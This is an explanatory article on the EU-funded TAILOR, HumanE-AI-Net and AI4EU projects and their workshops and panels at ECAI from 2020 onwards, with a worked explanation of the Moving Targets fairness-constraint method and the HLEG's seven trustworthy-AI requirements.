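# The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the EU's trustworthy-AI networks: TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4EU

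## What are TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4EU, and why did the EU fund them?

TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4EU were three research consortia that the European Union funded between 2019 and 2024 under Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. AI4EU came first and built the first version of the AI-on-Demand platform, an online service for sharing AI tools, data sets and expertise. TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net were networks of excellence, groups of research centres that share a research agenda, exchange staff and train doctoral students together. The EU funded the consortia because it thought European AI research was too scattered to compete internationally, and because it had committed itself to "trustworthy AI", which it defines as lawful, ethical and robust, and this policy still needed a scientific basis. The consortia met at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), among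 other places.

### ECAI and EurAI

ECAI covers AI in general. Researchers present papers in a main programme, and workshops and tutorials take place in the days before it. The first meeting called ECAI was in Orsay, near Paris, in 1982, but the organisers number the series from a 1974 conference in Brighton. EurAI's *History of ECAI* therefore lists the 2020 online meeting as the 24th. The conference took place every even year until 2022 and has been annual since 2023, most recently in Bremen in August 2026.

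EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, is the learned society behind the conference. It dates from July 1982 and took its present name in 2015. Its members are scientific associations, each with at least 25 people active in the field, according to EurAI's *About* page. These associations bid to host an edition of the conference, and EurAI organises it with the winner. The *Call for bids to host ECAI-2029* rules out bids from convention centres and tourism bureaus.

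ECAI 2020's *Call for Workshop Proposals* let anyone propose a workshop on any topic clearly relevant to the conference. Proposers sent the two workshop chairs a description, a list of organisers and an estimate of the audience. The organisers of an accepted workshop reviewed its submissions and decided whether to publish proceedings, and the conference could cancel the workshop if fewer than about ten people registered. For IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a committee chose among proposals by the interest of the topic, the quality of the proposal, the balance of the whole programme and the organisers' experience. Tutorial proposals go through a similar competition. ECAI 2025's *Call for Tutorials* asked for proposals of at most four pages for sessions of a half or a quarter of a day. It welcomed subjects such as trustworthiness and fairness, and discouraged tutorials that advocate a single avenue of research.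 Workshops and tutorials at ECAI are therefore the work of their organisers, and a place on the programme does not show that EurAI or the EU commissioned them.

The 2020 organisers chose a theme close to EU policy. In July 2019, *Call for Papers* (Magdalena, 2019) invited submissions to a June 2020 meeting in Santiago de Compostela under the title "Paving the way towards Human-Centric AI". The meeting eventually took place online, with its workshops in September.

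### The expert group and its seven requirements

The policy came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), a committee of 52 people from universities, business and civil society. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced their appointment on 14 June 2018 in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

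Trustworthy AI has three components in the guidelines. A lawful system complies with the laws that apply to it, and an ethical one respects ethical principles and values. A robust one is sound both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm that nobody intended. Under these the group set seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) explains roughly as follows:

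- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own, and someone supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the system protects personal data, and its operators look after the quality of the data and control who has access.
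- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, can trace what it did, and get an explanation that suits them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, regardless of disability.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and is sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

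The group also wrote an assessment list to help developers apply the requirements. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019. The final version, a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI, appeared in July 2020, the month the group's mandate ended. Such a checklist can prompt a company to ask whether doctors understand the explanations its software gives, but it does not provide techniques for producing those explanations, which the research consortia were supposed to find.

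### AI4EU and the shared platform

AI4EU started before the guidelines were final. It ran from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2021 and received its funding through the ICT-26 call for proposals, according to the project record in Fraunhofer's *A European AI On Demand Platform and Ecosystem*. HSToday reported that the Commission chose Thales, the French electronics and defence group, to coordinate it.

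The case for AI4EU was economic. According to *AI4EU*, a project description by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, large technology companies in North America and China dominated the resources that AI innovation depends on, and Europe would become more independent by pooling its own and opening them up. The platform was meant to let a small firm or a university group find a model, a data set or an expert in one place and try things out there. AI4EU also planned industrial pilots, EUR 3 million for small firms and start-ups, an observatory for the ethics of European AI projects, and research in five areas: explainable, physical, verifiable, collaborative and "integrative" AI. Explainable and verifiable AI are closely related to the HLEG's requirements on transparency and robustness, but research was one of several activities, and the main product was infrastructure.

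By the end of 2021, the consortium had built a community website with a catalogue of 89 assets, a search service, and AI4EU Experiments, a tool for assembling applications from ready-made AI modules. It had also run eight industrial pilots and mentored 41 technology suppliers, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. The catalogue was small for a platform meant to serve a continent, but the platform outlived the project. Two successors, AI4Europe and DeployAI, were running it at the time of its year-in-review (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2025).

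AI4EU was never one of the EU's networks of excellence in AI, although writers sometimes count it among them. Those networks came out of a later call, ICT-48, and AI4EU closed before they were halfway through their term.

### The ICT-48 call

According to CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the Commission thought Europe had many leading research centres whose "efforts are scattered", so that groups worked in isolation and duplicated one another's work. To address this, it planned to select up to four networks, each of which had to agree on a common research agenda, exchange researchers and set up doctoral programmes with industry. It considered up to EUR 12 million a suitable grant for each network, which could pass on up to a fifth of the money to outside groups. A further project, with up to EUR 2 million, would coordinate the networks and take over common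 tasks such as organising events.

The networks also had to use the AI-on-Demand platform. The Commission called it their "backbone" and wanted every tool and algorithm they developed to be available there. AI4EU, a separate and older project, supplied the platform, and the networks were meant to supply some of its content.

Trustworthiness is less prominent in the call than the later publicity might suggest. The Commission described ethical and trustworthy AI as "the trademark for AI 'made in Europe'", but the networks' main objective was to raise Europe's research capacity and attract talent, and the Commission expected them to contribute "also" to trustworthy AI. Applicants could choose among four technical areas: foundations of AI and trusted AI; robots; perception and interaction with humans; and AI hardware. The call does not mention the HLEG's seven requirements, and the link between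 the research and the guidelines came largely from the applicants.

In March 2020 the Commission selected five proposals for a total of EUR 50 million, with four grants of EUR 12 million and one of EUR 2 million. *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes the money as "seed funding" for larger investments. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, had campaigned for such funding since 2018, and its members coordinated four of the five selected projects. According to the European Commission's later *Networks of Excellence*, the investment has grown to more than EUR 100 million across nine projects.

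Besides TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net, the winners were ELISE, AI4Media and VISION. According to Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence*, ELISE received EUR 12 million for basic research driven by machine learning, and it built on ELLIS, an existing organisation of European machine-learning researchers. AI4Media worked on AI for the media sector and its effects on society and politics, and had 30 partners and 35 associate members, according to BSC. VISION, the coordinating project under Holger Hoos of Leiden University, linked the four networks with each other and with the Commission.

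Many institutions belong to several of these bodies. Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of "seed funding"* (2020) reports that Leiden's computer scientists joined both TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net. In CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI*, VISION's partners describe University College Cork as a link to AI4EU, EurAI and the HLEG. Such ties probably made EurAI's conference an easy place to meet. Because of this overlap, a network member's name on a conference programme is weak evidence that the network ran or paid for the event.

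### TAILOR

TAILOR focused on the foundations of trustworthy AI. Its coordinator, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden, was also a member of the HLEG, as Linköping University (2020) noted when it announced the grant on 19 March. The project began on 1 September 2020 with EUR 12 million from the EU. Sources give different end dates because the plan changed. The University of Bologna gives the original 36 months, to 31 August 2023, while the University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* gives 31 August 2024.

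The partner counts differ too, though less than they seem to. In the slides for its first workshop, TAILOR (2020) listed 54 partners in 20 countries, including ten industrial partners, among them Volkswagen, Bosch and Philips. The official CORDIS entry, *Sistemas de IA fiables, seguros y transparentes*, lists 58 participants besides the coordinator, Linköping. Five of those are linked third parties, which work for a partner without signing the grant agreement. Excluding them and including Linköping gives 54 again. Larger figures include laboratories that joined the network without becoming full partners. These numbered more than 60 in September 2020 and around 100 by February 2022, and they could apply to a "connectivity fund" for joint projects and research visits.

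TAILOR's scientific thesis is that trustworthy AI must combine three families of methods, which are learning, optimisation and reasoning. Learning fits a model to data, as when a program learns to recognise tumours from thousands of labelled scans. Optimisation searches for the best choice under a set of constraints, for instance when drawing up a staff timetable. Reasoning draws conclusions from explicitly written knowledge, such as rules or descriptions of what each action does. In *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, the CORDIS report on the project's first eighteen months, the TAILOR researchers attribute part of the present distrust of AI to black-box methods that rely only on data, and they ask how a radiologist can trust a system that analyses medical images. A purely learned model might give the radiologist little more than a score. The hope is that a system that also reasons from explicit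 medical knowledge could check the score against that knowledge and show its steps.

The project's official objective goes much further and calls the integration of the three "the only way" to trustworthy AI. This looks too strong, because the objective contains no argument against the obvious alternative of finding better ways to test and explain learned models as they are. The thesis is more sensibly read as a research bet, which the Commission hedged by giving ELISE the same sum to pursue machine learning.

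TAILOR divided the work into five research programmes. One dealt with trustworthiness directly and another with general frameworks for combining the three families of methods. The other three covered how systems decide and learn to act, how they reason and learn in a social setting, and "AutoAI", the automation of building AI systems. The project took its idea of trust from the HLEG. Its opening slides repeat the group's phrase "lawful, ethical and robust", and *Trustworthy AI*, an entry in TAILOR's later handbook, treats the group's definition as Europe's official one.

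### HumanE-AI-Net

HumanE-AI-Net started on the same day as TAILOR and, according to the dates in ILSP's *HumanE-AI-Net*, ended on the same day in August 2024. Paul Lukowicz of DFKI led it from Kaiserslautern. Its grant was presumably also near the EUR 12 million ceiling, because the EUR 50 million total matches the terms of the call so exactly. The official entry, CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*, lists 59 participants besides the coordinator. Six of them are linked third parties, which leaves 54 full partners including DFKI. Two organisations dropped out during the project.

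HumanE-AI-Net focused on trust in how a system interacts with people, whereas TAILOR focused on how the system works inside. The core challenge in HumanE-AI-Net's proposal is AI that can "understand" humans (the proposal's own quotation marks), adapt to complex real-world environments and behave appropriately in complex social settings. A system might reason flawlessly and still fail by this standard if it misjudges what its user wants or takes over a decision the user meant to keep. The network therefore brought in researchers from outside AI in the narrow sense, in human-computer interaction, cognitive science, social science and complexity science. Its aim was to enhance what people can do while respecting their autonomy, which Lukowicz and his colleagues contrasted with AI that replaces human intelligence. In the HLEG's terms, this approach emphasizes human agency and societal well-being.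 Measuring whether a system "understands" anybody is hard, and the proposal says little about how to do it.

HumanE-AI-Net is easy to confuse with Humane-AI, a smaller project that came before it. Humane-AI was a preparatory action under the EU's scheme for future and emerging technologies, set up to design a research agenda for human-centred AI. The page for ECAI 2020's *1st International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI* (2020) describes Humane-AI in those terms and credits it, rather than the network, as joint organiser with AI4EU, although the workshop took place on 4 September 2020, three days after the network's official start. Capitalisation doesn't show which project a document means, since DFKI's 2020 press release spells the network both "Humane-AI-Net" and "HumanE-AI-Net". The word "Net" is a more reliable sign.

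## What did the networks do at ECAI 2020, and how did they turn ethics guidelines into research problems?

The EU's AI projects were prominent in the programme of ECAI 2020. Two panels on 2 and 3 September covered European research policy, including strategy and funding. AI4EU and Humane-AI held a joint workshop on 4 September, and TAILOR opened its own two-day workshop that same morning. In these workshops, the projects tried to turn the ethics guidelines into research problems.

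### The TAILOR workshop

TAILOR's organisers planned their workshop before the network existed. In their first call for papers, they announced a meeting in Santiago on 8 and 9 June 2020, set a deadline of 15 March, and wrote that their community "builds upon a large H2020 proposal". Linköping announced the grant four days after that deadline. The workshop's date moved twice during the pandemic, and it opened on 4 September, three days after the project began. Most of the research on the programme must therefore have begun under other grants.

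The workshop had the same five themes as the network's research programmes, and the call presented each as a set of questions. On trustworthiness, TAILOR asked how to learn fair models from biased data, how to make decision processes explainable, and how transparent systems could increase users' trust. The theme on acting concerned systems that reason about the effects of their actions and learn from unexpected outcomes. Other questions dealt with negotiation among artificial agents and with tools that help novices and specialists build AI systems. The call covers fairness, transparency and robustness from the HLEG's list, but does not mention privacy or accountability, which are also on it.

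TAILOR accepted 36 of 49 submissions, 22 as long talks and 14 as short ones. This high acceptance rate and the organisers' willingness to hear papers that had already appeared elsewhere suggest that they mainly wanted to gather a community. In April 2021 Springer published 23 revised papers (11 full, six short and six position papers) in a volume called *Trustworthy AI*, though it counts 52 submissions rather than 49. According to *TAILOR 2020*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, eight of the papers came under trustworthiness and only three under "Paradigms", the theme closest to the network's central idea of combining methods.

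Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, traced part of the unfairness in machine learning to the learning algorithm. A classifier can add to historic bias in the data, the usual explanation for unfair predictions, by predicting an infrequent outcome for a minority group less often than it occurs. In an invented example, 20 per cent of the minority applicants in a bank's records received a loan, but a model too simple to pick up what distinguishes those applicants might approve only 10 per cent. Cleaning the data is therefore not always enough to make a system fair. Engineers often keep models simple to avoid fitting accidents of the training data, and Cunningham and Delany warned that the techniques they use, called regularisation, can make the bias worse. A follow-up, *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021),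 links stronger underestimation to greater noise, meaning the error that even the best possible model would make.

In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) studied the more abstract problem of how to tell whether a rule promotes a value. They model norms as limits on what autonomous agents may do, and define exactly what it means for a norm to align with a given value. Their test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. In game theory, a situation is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone, and Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Montes and Sierra define counterparts of both for alignment with a value. Their framework accepts any formally modelled value, so people still have to decide which values to model and how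 to measure them.

### New Foundations for Human-Centered AI

The Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI (NeHuAI) started from the ethics guidelines. On its ECAI 2020 page, the organisers argued that many popular AI methods fail the HLEG's requirements, with deep learning as their main example. Deep-learning systems have very little ability to explain their results, which undermines transparency and also accountability, since it is hard to answer for a decision whose reasons nobody knows. Engineers usually cannot formally verify that such a system is correct or determine the conditions under which it fails, so its technical robustness remains uncertain. People also lack methods for questioning or influencing a system's decisions, which weakens human oversight.

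This argument covers four of the seven requirements. The organisers named no technical gap for privacy, fairness or societal well-being, although the public seems to care a good deal about privacy. AI4EU surveyed 4,000 people in eight EU countries the following year, and respondents gave priority to privacy and data protection among the seven requirements (Cortés and Scantamburlo, *Ethical Observatory Report*, 2021).

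Teresa Scantamburlo, who helped run AI4EU's observatory on AI and society, gave the opening keynote on the guidelines. After lunch, Alessandro Saffiotti presented AI4EU's view of human-centred AI, and Paul Lukowicz presented HumanE-AI's. The ECAI 2020 programme also included half an hour of group work in a "virtual brain walk" and ten minutes for its outcomes. *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI* (Saffiotti, Serafini and Lukowicz, 2020) was published on 31 August, four days before the workshop, so it contains nothing from these discussions.

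dblp's *NeHuAI@ECAI 2020* lists eight papers from the main sessions and seven short ones. Their subjects include the interpretation of random forests (models that combine many decision trees), social robots that accompany people, and the right level of explanation for a given situation. A few, such as a paper on counting vehicles with several cameras, have little obvious connection with the guidelines. Three of the four sessions had the names of AI4EU research areas: explainable, collaborative and integrative AI. According to Cortés and Scantamburlo, the observatory advised AI4EU's researchers on how the guidelines related to their areas. Verifiable AI was one of those areas too, and the organisers had named verification as a gap, but it had no session of its own.

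### A fairness rule as a constraint

*Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks* (Detassis, Lombardi and Milano, 2020), a paper in NeHuAI's session on integrative AI, addressed fairness. It proposed a method called Moving Targets, which makes an ordinary learning algorithm follow a rule that its developer has written down. AI4EU partly funded the work.

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers, called labels. Let $X$ be the inputs, $t$ the list of true labels, and $f(X;\theta)$ the predictions of a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest loss. Detassis and colleagues add a set $C$, which contains every list of predictions that obeys the rule, and pose the problem

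$$\min_{\theta}\; L(y,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad y=f(X;\theta)\ \text{and}\ y\in C.$$

The rule applies to the whole list of predictions at once. Fairness between groups requires this because a difference in rates cannot be seen in a single decision.

A more common approach is to penalise the model for breaking the rule. Training then minimises $L+\lambda V$, where $L$ is the loss, $V$ measures the violation and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the violation counts. The developer tries different weights until the violation is low enough. At the TAILOR workshop, Lombardi, Baldo and colleagues (2020) proved in *An Analysis of Regularized Approaches for Constrained Machine Learning* that this search can miss the best solution. A model can have the lowest loss within a given limit on $V$ and still not minimise the sum for any $\lambda$. Any model that does minimise the sum has the lowest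 loss among all models that violate the rule no more than it does.

Suppose only three models exist. Model 1 has loss 0 and violation 10, model 2 has loss 8 and violation 4, and model 3 has loss 10 and violation 0. If the limit on violations is 4, model 2 is the best choice. If violations are instead added to the loss with a weight $\lambda$, model 2 beats model 1 only if $8+4\lambda<10\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ above 4/3, and it beats model 3 only if $8+4\lambda<10$, which requires $\lambda$ below 1/2. No weight satisfies both conditions.

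Lombardi and colleagues accept that penalties work well in many practical cases, but they describe another problem. Many training methods need a smooth penalty, so developers replace yes-or-no outputs with numbers between 0 and 1. A model can then satisfy a demand for equal numbers of yes and no answers by answering 0.5 every time. Researchers are still debating whether to use penalties or constraints, and *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning.

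Moving Targets does without the penalty and changes the labels instead. The learner first trains on the true labels as usual. If its predictions $y$ break the rule, an optimisation program looks for new labels $z$ that obey the rule and stay close both to the true labels and to the predictions:

$$\min_{z\in C}\; L(z,t)+\frac{1}{\alpha}L(z,y).$$

Closeness to the predictions matters because the model may be unable to reach targets that are far away from them. A smaller $\alpha$ gives it more weight. If the predictions already obey the rule, the program tries to win back accuracy by looking for permitted labels nearer to the true ones, within a distance $\beta$ of the predictions:

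$$\min_{z\in C}\; L(z,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad L(z,y)\leq\beta.$$

In either case, the learner then trains again with $z$ in place of $t$, and its new predictions go back to the optimiser. The experiments ran for 15 rounds. The learner needs no information about the rule and the optimiser needs none about the model, so a developer can use standard software for both. However, Detassis and colleagues cannot guarantee in general that the process converges. K. C. and Lee (2022) alternate similar steps in *Iterative Supervised Learning for Regression with Constraints* and also describe convergence as hard to establish.

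A small example shows how this works for fairness. All its figures are invented. A bank has records on 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and it approved 60 from A and 20 from B. The paper measures discrimination with an index called DIDI. For a single protected feature, such as race, the index is

$$\text{DIDI}=\sum_{g}\sum_{j}\left|p_{j}-p_{j,g}\right|,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of all people who get outcome $j$ and $p_{j,g}$ is the share within group $g$. The bank's overall approval rate is 40 per cent and each group is 20 points away from it. The same is true of rejections, so the index is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The paper sets the limit at a fifth of the index in the training data, here 0.16. New labels meet it if the groups differ by at most eight approvals.

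Suppose the first model also approves 60 and 20 people, but disagrees with the bank about 20 applicants in each group, half of them in each direction. With $\alpha=1$, the optimiser can label these 40 people either way for the same penalty, because any label contradicts either the bank or the model. It therefore approves the disputed applicants in B and rejects those in A, giving 50 approvals in A and 30 in B. To reduce the gap from 20 to eight, it must change 12 more labels on which the bank and the model agree. The model then trains on the new labels. If it reproduces them only roughly, with 52 approvals in A and 38 in B, the gap is 14 and another round begins.

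Detassis and colleagues tested Moving Targets on seven public data sets with 150 to 92,650 examples. Two of the tests used fairness rules, with race as the protected feature. In one, a small neural network predicted income from census records of 32,561 people. The method lowered the network's accuracy from 86.7 to 84.1 per cent and cut its discrimination index to 22 per cent of the index in the data, slightly above the limit of 20 per cent. In the other, which used data on violent crime in 2,215 communities, the network met the limit, but the share of the variation it explained (R²) fell from 0.56 to 0.48. In the text printed for NeHuAI, they mention accuracy gains over the first model on both data sets, which these figures do not show.

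They also compared several approaches on the census data. In the table, a violation of 0 means the model met the limit, and the maximum is 1.

| Approach | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Targets, neural network | 84.1% | 0.1 |
| Moving Targets, logistic regression | 80.5% | 0 |
| Moving Targets, tree ensemble | 76% | 0 |
| Labels adjusted once before training, neural network | 86.5% | 0 |
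| Fixed penalty, logistic regression | 83.4% | 1 or more |
| Penalty with automatically adjusted weights, neural network | 87% | 1 or more |

Both penalty methods failed to meet the limit, which supports using constraints. The case for repeated adjustment is weaker here. Adjusting the labels once, an older and simpler technique, met the limit on the census data while losing less accuracy. Repetition helped more when the rule required very uneven classes to become roughly equal in size. On red-wine data, for example, Moving Targets satisfied the rule with 50.6 per cent accuracy, while the single adjustment reached 48 per cent and did not satisfy it. All these results are for the training data. On new census records the network was almost as accurate, but its constraint score was 1.55 times as high, so a developer who needs a firm limit would have to check it again after training.

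The index captures one part of the HLEG's fairness requirement, that outcomes should not differ much between groups, and it gives developers a limit they can enforce. But it does not distinguish between helping one group and harming the other, so in the bank example, approving 12 more people in B and rejecting 12 more in A count as equally good. A bank could also meet the limit while turning down the most reliable applicants in B, because the index does not measure whether decisions are right. It treats each protected feature separately, so a system could treat women and older people acceptably overall and still treat older women badly. The limit in the experiments is a fraction of past discrimination, which makes it looser where the past record is worse. The index does not cover accessibility for people with disabilities, which the requirement includes.

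Experts disagree about how far this kind of engineering can go. Cortés and Scantamburlo describe one camp that wants above all to build ethical principles into software and tools, and another that sees severe limits in a purely technical approach. They cite Marcus Arvan's argument that existing ways of programming ethics are too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable. Moving Targets could be called too strict, since it enforces only the formula. That strictness matters less if developers treat the constraint as one of several checks.

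### The EU Challenges panels

Alberto Bugarín of the University of Santiago de Compostela and Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center set up the two panels as part of the conference programme, with a support team from AI4EU's observatory. No network officially organised either panel. According to ECAI 2020's *EU Challenges* (2020), the aim was to discuss European AI initiatives between the end of Horizon 2020 and the start of its successor, Horizon Europe.

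The panel on 2 September was about the EU's AI strategy. ECAI 2020's *Panel 1* (2020) lists Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry; Barry O'Sullivan, president of EurAI and vice-president of the HLEG; Mikaela Poulymenopoulou of the agency that runs the European Research Council; and Paul Desruelle of AI Watch, the Commission's monitoring service. Suso Baleato, a member of the OECD's expert group on AI, moderated. The organisers asked how Europe could build technical capacity, prepare for social and economic change, and keep AI within ethical and legal limits when the pandemic might reduce funding.

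The next day Michela Milano moderated a panel on European research. Fredrik Heintz spoke for TAILOR, Lukowicz for HumanE-AI-Net, Samuel Kaski for ELISE, Yiannis Kompatsiaris for AI4Media and Holger Hoos for CLAIRE. In ECAI 2020's *Paul Lukowicz* (2020), the organisers noted that the EU sees itself as a leader in human-centric AI and asked, "are these claims true?" The speakers were not well placed to answer sceptically, because four represented networks the EU had just funded and Hoos coordinated VISION, the fifth project from the same call.

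Cortés and Foffano (2020) summarised both discussions in *EU challenges for an AI human-centric approach*. They reported agreement that ethics should drive the technology Europe builds. They wrote that Europe was strong in research but had not turned this strength into products that mattered on the global market, and that it needed long-term funding and less fragmentation among member states. They also wanted lawyers, philosophers and designers involved in AI research. Cortés and Foffano belonged to the panels' support team and did not attribute views to individual speakers, so it is hard to tell how broad the agreement was.

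They also raised the concern of how to define European ethical values and promote their adoption "without regulations". The guidelines were not legally binding, and following them can put a developer at a disadvantage. On the census data, Moving Targets lowered the neural network's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, a loss that a competitor who ignored the guidelines would have avoided. The Commission proposed a regulation on AI the following year.

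### People with several posts

Many people appear in both the panels and the workshops. The table combines the speaker lists with the workshop programmes and CLAIRE's *AI Researchers convened at ECAI TAILOR workshop*, which names the chairs of TAILOR's themes.

| Person | Posts | Part in ECAI 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Barry O'Sullivan | President of EurAI, vice-president of the HLEG | Panel speaker; co-organiser and editor for TAILOR's workshop |
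| Fredrik Heintz | Member of the HLEG, coordinator of TAILOR | Panel speaker; chair and editor for TAILOR's workshop |
| Michela Milano | EurAI and AI4EU | Panel moderator; co-organiser and editor for TAILOR's workshop; co-author at both workshops |
| Holger Hoos | CLAIRE, coordinator of VISION | Panel speaker; co-organiser and theme chair at TAILOR's workshop |
| Paul Lukowicz | Coordinator of HumanE-AI-Net | Panel speaker; keynote speaker and editor for NeHuAI |
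| Teresa Scantamburlo | AI4EU's observatory | Support team for the panels; keynote speaker at NeHuAI |

O'Sullivan, the most widely involved, held senior posts in both EurAI and the HLEG and co-edited TAILOR's first book. The overlap was useful because researchers who wanted to know what a requirement meant could ask someone who had helped write it. But it also meant that few people at these events had a reason to ask whether the seven requirements were the right starting point for research.

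## Did the networks keep using ECAI after 2020?

After 2020, ECAI met only twice while TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net were running: in Vienna in July 2022, jointly with the international conference IJCAI, and in Kraków in autumn 2023. It did not meet in 2021, and both networks ended in August 2024, less than two months before that year's conference in Santiago de Compostela. Neither the Vienna nor the Kraków programme lists a network as the organiser of a workshop. The strongest link after 2020 is a workshop about the AI-on-Demand platform at the Santiago conference.

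The table sorts the relevant workshops by the strongest link that their own pages support.

| Link to a network or the platform | Workshops at ECAI, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| The network or the platform organised it | AI-on-Demand platform (2024) |
| A network funded or formally endorsed it | None known |
| The workshop's pages name a network | VeriLearn, on verifying learning systems (2023) |
| Only people or themes in common | AI evaluation and human-AI communication (2022); AEQUITAS, on fairness (2023 to 2025); human-AI collaboration (2025); TRUST-AI (2025 and 2026) |

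### The AI-on-Demand workshop

The platform's workshop ran all day on Saturday 19 October 2024. ECAI 2024's *Workshops* (2024) lists four organisers: Barry O'Sullivan and Gabriel González-Castañé of University College Cork, Jennifer Renoux of Örebro University, and Antti Ainamo, who studies how people organise work on AI. O'Sullivan had been the most widely involved person at ECAI 2020. According to the organisers' biographies from University College Cork, González-Castañé had worked with the Commission and the HLEG while the group prepared its guidelines. By 2024 his work centred on the networks of excellence and the platform.

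In their call for submissions, published by University College Cork (2024), the organisers asked European researchers to describe how they had used the platform and how they had offered their own services through it. They promised to post every accepted submission without changes. According to the advance notice from AI-on-Demand (2024), Long Pham of University College Cork would introduce the platform, its technical team would demonstrate the tools, Renoux would speak about the part researchers could play, and Carolyn Kelleher, also from Cork, would present the plan for attracting users. Discussion sessions would collect feedback. Every listed speaker either organised the workshop or presented on the platform's behalf, so the plan looks more like a product presentation than a users' meeting. The notice was published before the workshop, so it does not record how many users came.

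According to the call, the workshop would bring the platform's users together "for the first time". AI4EU had started work on the platform almost six years earlier, and the Commission had wanted it to be the backbone of the networks. If the call is right, the platform's users had no gathering of their own during the networks' four years. The platform's staff had already said goodbye to the networks in AI-on-Demand's *Newsletter #2* (2024), dated 30 September. According to European Digital Innovation Hubs (2024), AI4EU's successors were by then sustaining the platform. The workshop is therefore good evidence that the platform used ECAI, but not that TAILOR or HumanE-AI-Net did.

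### VeriLearn

TAILOR's clearest appearance after 2020 is on KU Leuven's website *The Verifying Learning AI Systems (VeriLearn) Workshop* (2023), which lists "EU Tailor project" under "Other Events and Projects", next to another EU project, TUPLES, and a workshop at a different conference. The website does not mention funding or endorsement from TAILOR.

The subject was nevertheless close to the networks' concerns, since NeHuAI's organisers had named verification as a gap in 2020. Verification means proving that a program meets its requirements, and software engineers have done it for decades. VeriLearn's organisers asked how to get comparable guarantees for software that learns and changes with experience, and what the limits of verification are. According to KU Leuven, they suggested that benchmark statistics and procedural safeguards might have to be used beyond those limits.

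The programme KU Leuven (2023) published for 1 October contains twelve papers, half with authors from that university. Several dealt with robustness, including two by Lorenzo Cascioli, Laurens Devos and Jesse Davis on ensembles of decision trees and on faster verification. A robustness verifier checks whether any small change to an input could change the model's answer. A proof must cover every such change, not just the sample that testing tries. Decision trees make the proof easier because they split inputs at fixed thresholds, such as an income of 30,000 euros, so each final branch covers a simple range of inputs. The verifier can check whether the permitted changes overlap with a combination of branches that gives a different answer. Faster verification is useful because a large ensemble has a great many combinations.

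In his invited talk, Giuseppe De Giacomo discussed "framed autonomy", in which a system may act freely within boundaries set by someone else. The boundaries are rules written in a temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never pay an invoice before someone approves it". A program translates the rules into an automaton that tracks whether the system is still complying. The program then treats the system and its environment as opponents in a game and computes the "winning region", the set of situations from which the system can comply whatever the environment does. If the rules only forbid things, the system may take any action that keeps it inside this region.

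Suppose a robot must never run out of power before it reaches its charger. Each step uses one unit of charge, and a closed door may add one step to its way back. While that delay is possible, the robot's charge must exceed its distance from the charger. With seven units left at a distance of four steps, it may go one step further away, which leaves six units and a distance of five. It may not go two steps further, because it would then have five units for a journey of six or seven steps. People choose the rule, and the robot decides everything else. This would turn the HLEG's requirement of human oversight into a rule that a machine can enforce, provided the rule and the description of the environment are correct.

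VeriLearn also shows that a conference programme can easily omit a network's minor involvement in a workshop. The workshop list from ECAI 2023 (2023) describes VeriLearn at length but doesn't mention TAILOR, which appears only on the workshop's own site. If the list names no network for a workshop, a network is unlikely to have played a leading role, but it could still have contributed a speaker or a small grant.

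### Shared people and themes

A large role for the networks would probably have been visible, because other EU projects advertised theirs. In Kraków, eight EU-funded projects on awareness in machines held an open meeting under the name of their funding scheme. The same day, AEQUITAS, a separate EU project on fairness, put its name on a workshop. AI-on-Demand's announcement, *First AEQUITAS Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI* (2023), states that AEQUITAS was organising the workshop and mentions neither TAILOR nor HumanE-AI-Net.

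The AEQUITAS workshop at ECAI 2023 took up a problem that the fairness work at ECAI 2020 had left open. Its description mentions "intersectional" discrimination, for example against older women, which the index used in Moving Targets can miss. Its organisers also thought that researchers still lacked a comprehensive understanding of what bias means in AI and which remedies are both feasible and justified. They invited papers on fairness measures, auditing, law and "impossibility results", which are proofs that a system cannot satisfy certain fairness measures at the same time. The workshop returned in 2024 with O'Sullivan among its three organisers, and in 2025 without him. His involvement and the platform's publicity connect AEQUITAS to the people around the networks, but they do not make it a network event.

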